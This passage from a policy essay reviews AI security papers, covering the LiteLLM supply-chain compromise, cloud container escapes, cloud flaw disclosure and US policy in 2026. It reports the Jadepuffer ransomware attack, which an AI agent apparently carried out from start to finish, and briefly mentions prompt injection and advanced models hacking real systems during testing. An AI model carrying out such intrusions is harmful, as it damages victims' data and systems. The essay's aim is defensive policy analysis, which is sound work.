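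Well-known measures would have stopped this at several points. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to a version it had already checked, the build process would not have fetched the malicious one. If LiteLLM had kept its publishing credentials away from the scanner, the scanner could not have stolen them. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were not affected because that package specified the exact version of each component. LiteLLM has since rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and a stricter separation of releases.

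Sherman's third method is relevant here because the danger came from a supplier's supplier. But asking about ownership and nationality would not have revealed a problem, because LiteLLM and Trivy were both legitimate projects. A bill of materials might have helped a company find out afterward whether it used one of the compromised versions, but it would not have prevented the theft. The malware also targeted passwords and keys, which are not among the seven components even though they can give access to most of them.

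### The Jadepuffer attack

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported what it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. It named the attacker Jadepuffer. The agent got in through Langflow, a free program for building AI applications, which the victim had left open to the internet. It collected credentials, moved to the victim's main database server and damaged the data there to demand payment. WatchGuard's *JADEPUFFER* notes that nearly everything known about the attack comes from Sysdig.

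The flaw in Langflow, catalogued publicly as CVE-2025-3248, let anyone run code on the server without logging in. In May 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed it as a flaw that attackers were already using, according to ManageEngine. More than a year later, the victim still had not installed the fix. Hive Pro's *JADEPUFFER* adds that the agent also exploited a flaw from 2021.

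Updating Langflow or keeping it off the public internet would have closed the way in. Stricter separation between Langflow and the database could have contained the damage. Offline backups, which Sherman recommends for stored data, would have made the extortion much less effective. These defenses are ordinary, although the attacker was new. This victim had plenty of time to fix the flaw, though fast AI attackers may leave defenders less time to fix new ones.

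Both attacks support Sherman's claim that existing practice covers a great deal. LiteLLM and Langflow are closest to APIs and SDKs on the list of seven, but neither is an exact match. Sherman says the list does not include every program that handles AI data, so a company should not use it as a complete inventory.

The largest omission is AI agents, which Sherman leaves out for simplicity because they have permissions and act partly on their own. As a result, the list doesn't cover what an agent is allowed to do. It also has no separate entry for the emails and documents a model reads while it works, which can contain prompt injections. A company could add both and ask the same questions about them. Poisoning is also more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot, because the agent can run an attacker's program on its user's computer instead of just giving a bad answer.

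## The 2025 and 2026 papers on cloud infrastructure and the reporting of its flaws

Sherman's paper covers the data behind AI but not the rented computers that store and process it. Sara Ann Brackett, an associate director at the Initiative, has written three papers about these computers. In *Cloudbusting* (2025), she asks what should make a government or company trust a cloud provider. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) covers how flaws in cloud services become public and why many never do. *Supply chain* (2026), a chapter of an Atlantic Council report on American AI policy, includes a list of government institutions that need repair. Herr gave feedback on the first two papers.

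### The services underneath a model

A company that trains or runs a model in the cloud uses several services at once. Brackett describes six kinds in the March 2026 brief. The last column of the table gives hypothetical examples of what a flaw in each kind could cause.

| Service | What it does for AI | What a flaw could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and virtualization | Allocates processors and coordinates training | One customer reads another's work or stops a training run |
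| Data and storage | Holds training data, weights and outputs | A thief copies the weights or poisons the data |
| Monitoring and logging | Records activity so that engineers can spot and investigate intrusions | Nobody notices an intruder, or the logs reveal users' questions |
| Identity and access management | Controls which people and programs can use what | One stolen login opens most of the other services |
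| AI runtimes and serving software | Loads models and runs them for many users | Conversations or weights leak from a running model |
| Web and API gateways | Carries requests to the model and answers back | Strangers use the model, or real users lose access to it |

An intruder who controls the identity service may not need a flaw in any other service, as the Sunburst campaign showed. Logging is easier to overlook. A logging failure may expose little by itself, but afterward the company can't tell what the intruder took.

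Some of these services now come from newer companies, sometimes called neo-clouds, that rent out computers specifically for AI. These companies, such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius, do much of their business with the older providers. According to Brackett, Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and Google agreed in 2025 to use CoreWeave to deliver computing power to OpenAI. An OpenAI customer could therefore depend on a CoreWeave machine because of a contract between OpenAI and Google.

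Brackett worries that neo-clouds have no long record of security and reliability, and that customers desperate for scarce chips will not ask many questions. This is plausible, but Brackett has no figures showing that neo-clouds suffer more break-ins than the hyperscale providers.

### The NVIDIA container flaw

A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same computer. This isolation is weaker than that of virtual machines, which a hypervisor manages, because all the containers on a computer share the core of one operating system, while each virtual machine has its own. In a container escape, a program breaks out of its container and gains access to the host, the computer on which the container runs.

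Most AI programs need specialized chips, and NVIDIA makes the most popular ones. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets a program in a container use NVIDIA's chips. To do this, the toolkit has to perform some operations on the host with more privileges than the container has. In July 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit that made a container escape possible. A link in the Atlantic Council's edition of the March brief (2026) identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-23266.

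If an AI cloud service lets customers upload their own containers and puts several customers on one host, an attacker can rent time and upload a container designed to exploit the flaw. When the toolkit connects the container to the chip, the attacker gains control of the host and can read the other customers' data and model weights. The attacker doesn't need to guess a password or send a model hidden instructions.

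Switching to another provider would not necessarily have helped, because many providers rent out NVIDIA chips and use the same toolkit. Providers can also make the same mistake separately. Wiz had earlier found similar flaws in Microsoft's and Google's cloud services for PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database, although the companies had developed them independently.

The consequences of an escape depend on what else is on the host. A provider that gives each customer a separate virtual machine or a whole computer has a second barrier. Customers usually can't see which arrangement they have, so they have to trust what the provider tells them.

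### Trust, nationality and location

In *Cloudbusting*, Brackett argues that easily checked facts about a cloud provider, such as where it has its headquarters or data centers, reveal little about its security. A misconfigured login service is just as dangerous in Paris as in Virginia. Governments often judge providers by such facts, but Brackett wants them to give priority to technical evidence, and to keep checking it instead of approving a company once.

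One model for this is "zero trust", in which a system checks every request, even from someone already inside. Brackett compares it to an office building where each room needs its own key, instead of one where anyone who signs in at the front desk can wander around.

Location rules can also create work that does little for security. The US Defense Department restricted who could work on its cloud systems. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft had dealt with the restriction by having people with security clearances but little technical expertise supervise engineers, some of them in China. The supervisors could hardly have recognized a malicious command. Microsoft has reportedly ended this arrangement for the department.

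Data localization rules, which require data to be stored inside a country, can be dangerous in a war. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine suspended its rules and moved essential government data abroad so that it would survive if Russia destroyed Ukrainian data centers. Estonia keeps a backup of its government systems in Luxembourg for similar reasons.

The case for sovereignty rules is better than these examples suggest, because governments worry about more than hackers. The CLOUD Act of 2018 made explicit that American authorities with a warrant can demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored in Europe. Even a provider with perfect security would have to comply. Governments also struggle to enforce their own laws against a company with no staff or equipment in the country, as Brackett acknowledges.

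American officials worry about jurisdiction too. The United States has investigated Alibaba's cloud business, partly because China requires technology companies to report vulnerabilities they discover to the government. If American officials distrust a Chinese provider because of Chinese law, European officials can reasonably ask whether American law is a reason to distrust American providers.

The best technical answer to this problem is confidential computing, in which a program runs in an isolated part of the hardware that is meant to keep even the provider out, and the customer can check remotely that the right code is running. Brackett says the necessary equipment is not yet widely available or cheap enough. In the meantime, a customer can hold its own encryption keys, but that mainly protects stored data, not a running model.

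Brackett is therefore more persuasive about hackers than about foreign governments. The evidence on cost is also one-sided, since it relies partly on filings by the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies that would have to follow the rules. But the recommendation is moderate. Brackett accepts that nationality and location matter, and asks governments not to restrict access "based exclusively on the location" of the infrastructure. Where they do restrict it, Brackett wants them to warn providers well in advance and name the countries they distrust, instead of approving a short list and excluding everyone else.

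The two concerns are hard to separate. France's SecNumCloud certification, for example, limits foreign ownership, so Google partnered with the French company Thales to offer a local version of its cloud. This may give some protection against American legal orders, but much less against a flaw in Google's software, which the French version would probably share.

### How a flaw becomes public, and how a cloud flaw stays hidden

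When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the first step toward making it public is usually to give it a CVE identifier, a reference number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. NIST then adds details to its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), such as the flaw's severity and the affected products. Companies' scanning tools use this information to look for vulnerable software. If there is evidence that attackers have used the flaw, CISA can add it to the much shorter Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. The Langflow flaw in the Jadepuffer attack went through this process.

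In March 2026, according to Brackett, the NVD contained 339,010 vulnerabilities and CISA's catalog of exploited ones contained 1,551, fewer than one in 200. A busy security team can use the shorter list to decide what to fix first. Flaws missing from it may still be dangerous, because attackers try to avoid leaving evidence and CISA can list only the flaws it knows have been exploited.

NIST said in early 2025 that the number of flaws submitted had risen 32 percent during 2024 and that its backlog was still growing. AI has since made it faster to find flaws. It also produces many bad reports, which programmers have to read before rejecting them.

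Cloud services fit this system poorly. A CVE identifier is most obviously useful when customers have to install a fix and need to know which one, as did anyone who ran the NVIDIA toolkit on their own machines. But when the flaw is in a service that the provider runs, the provider can fix it for everyone overnight, without customers doing anything and without having to tell anyone that the flaw existed.

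Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws of this kind. Brackett considers neither policy a full solution, because they cover only critical flaws and each company decides which of its own flaws are critical. A flaw without an identifier can't enter CISA's catalog, even if attackers have used it. The public figures therefore make cloud services look safer than they are, and nobody outside the providers can calculate by how much.

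A customer still has reasons to care about a flaw that is already fixed. Someone may have exploited it the week before the fix, in which case the customer should search its logs and change its passwords. A company choosing between providers might want to know whether one of them makes the same kind of mistake every few months. Other providers could check whether they have the flaw too.

Other sources of information fill only part of the gap. The hyperscale providers pay outside researchers who report flaws, and Google's cloud program paid $3,574,399 in the year before Brackett's brief. But providers set the terms of these programs and do not have to publish the results. Wiz supports a public database of cloud flaws, but providers are not required to contribute to it. No one is responsible for checking whether a flaw found in one provider's cloud also exists in the others.

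### What Brackett wants governments to do

Brackett wants the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, to lead a government-backed system for collecting data on cloud flaws. It would cover minor as well as critical flaws, along with common configuration errors, and give priority to weaknesses that several large providers share. *Cloudbusting* goes a little further and says governments should require providers to share security information with them. Neither paper specifies a deadline, a penalty or the least serious flaw that a provider would have to report, so the proposal's cost is hard to estimate.

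Most of the other remedies would restore institutions that have weakened or disappeared. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major incidents until the Department of Homeland Security disbanded it in early 2025. After intruders broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service in 2023, the board recommended that providers disclose flaws even when customers have nothing to fix. Brackett wants a new board with enough staff, clear rules about which incidents it can investigate, and the power to compel companies to produce evidence.

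In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill to create a board covering both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The second board is closer to Brackett's proposal for an AI board that would also examine cloud incidents. If investigators could look only at what a model did, they might miss that the attacker got in through a login service.

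Almost everyone involved says they want to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about threats with each other or the government. But it lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has kept it going with short extensions, the latest of which ends on December 11, 2026. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defense bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, will not support a long renewal without new limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of threatening free speech. The Trump administration wants a renewal without such conditions.

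Lawmakers have also tried to protect the CVE system. In 2025, CISA extended the contract for running it only at the last minute. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, described a plan to write CISA's role in the system into law.

In *Supply chain*, Brackett also calls for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where companies and the government would exchange warnings about attacks on AI systems. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended one in 2025, but there appears to be no public sign that it has opened.

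Brackett also recommends that the government encourage developers of critical AI infrastructure to use memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust. In older languages like C, a programmer's mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers have long exploited such mistakes. Memory-safe languages prevent most of them automatically. But rewriting old code is slow and expensive, and a new language doesn't protect against stolen passwords or badly configured servers. Brackett therefore also wants the federal government to fund independent audits of important open-source packages. There seems to have been no major federal program for either by late 2026.

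### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Brackett would leave general security to established bodies such as CISA and NIST. Specialists such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, would work on problems unique to AI. Otherwise, a small group of AI experts could end up responsible for securing all the software that AI uses.

On June 2, 2026, the day after *Supply chain* came out, President Trump signed an executive order that divided the work differently. According to Austin and Barsky's *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026), developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability helps determine which models qualify. The order also directed CISA to help agencies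 and infrastructure operators get AI tools for defense, and it ruled out mandatory licensing of models.

Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes how responsibilities are divided among agencies. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws, although it had done little on AI policy until a few months earlier. NIST, which includes CAISI, is only consulted on the test and on the arrangements for sharing models. CISA has important duties, but it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The government gave CISA more work without first making the repairs that Brackett considers necessary.

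The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, started in July. It collects reports of flaws from companies and the government, uses AI to help sort them, and coordinates repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle does not order companies to fix anything, and that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive reports or work with CISA's existing programs. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first.

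That would help a bank with hundreds of flaws to fix and a small security team. It does not close the gap that Brackett identified, because participation is voluntary and a cloud provider can still fix a flaw in its own service without disclosing it.

### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Disclosure brings legal risk as well as administrative work. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws to Gold Eagle. Cloud providers would have the same worry. If reporting flaws is risky, companies have a reason not to look hard for them. A disclosure law would probably need some protection for companies that report promptly, but the uncertain future of the information-sharing law makes a promise of protection harder to believe.

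The volume of reports is another problem, because if every provider had to publish every minor flaw, the NVD's backlog would grow and important entries would be harder to find. Brackett recognizes that security requirements can impose prohibitive costs. Reporting minor flaws in bulk, perhaps as quarterly totals by type, would cost much less than giving each one an identifier and would still show which mistakes a provider keeps making.

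Publishing flaws can also help attackers. Brackett cites Google research that found an average of five days between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, down from 32. This is a serious danger for ordinary software, because many customers take longer than five days to install a fix. It is a weaker reason to keep flaws in cloud services secret, because the provider can fix them before disclosing them.

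The exception is a flaw that several providers share, which is the kind Brackett most wants to see published. If Microsoft had described its PostgreSQL flaw before Google fixed the similar one, attackers would have known where to look. Providers would first need a way to warn each other privately and agree on a publication date. Security researchers already do this when a flaw affects several companies' products.

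Other critics think new rules are the wrong response to AI hacking. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, prefers stronger security everywhere to new controls on AI systems. Its vice president Daniel Castro said that "the only solution" is for American companies to use AI for defense. Most of Brackett's proposals are compatible with ITIF's preference, because they would strengthen defense without restricting what AI companies can build. Castro's claim goes too far, because a customer can use AI to examine its own software but can't use it to inspect a provider's internal systems without the provider's permission.

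Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, objects to regulation more generally. In CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), he says that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. That concern is fair for rules that specify how to test a particular kind of model, but a duty to report flaws should last longer because it does not depend on how a provider's technology works.

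Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported on December 2 that House Democrats planned to seek new rules after advanced models hacked real systems during testing, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Better enforcement might deter some attacks, but it would not make cloud providers disclose the flaws they fix themselves, because they have no general duty to do so in the United States.
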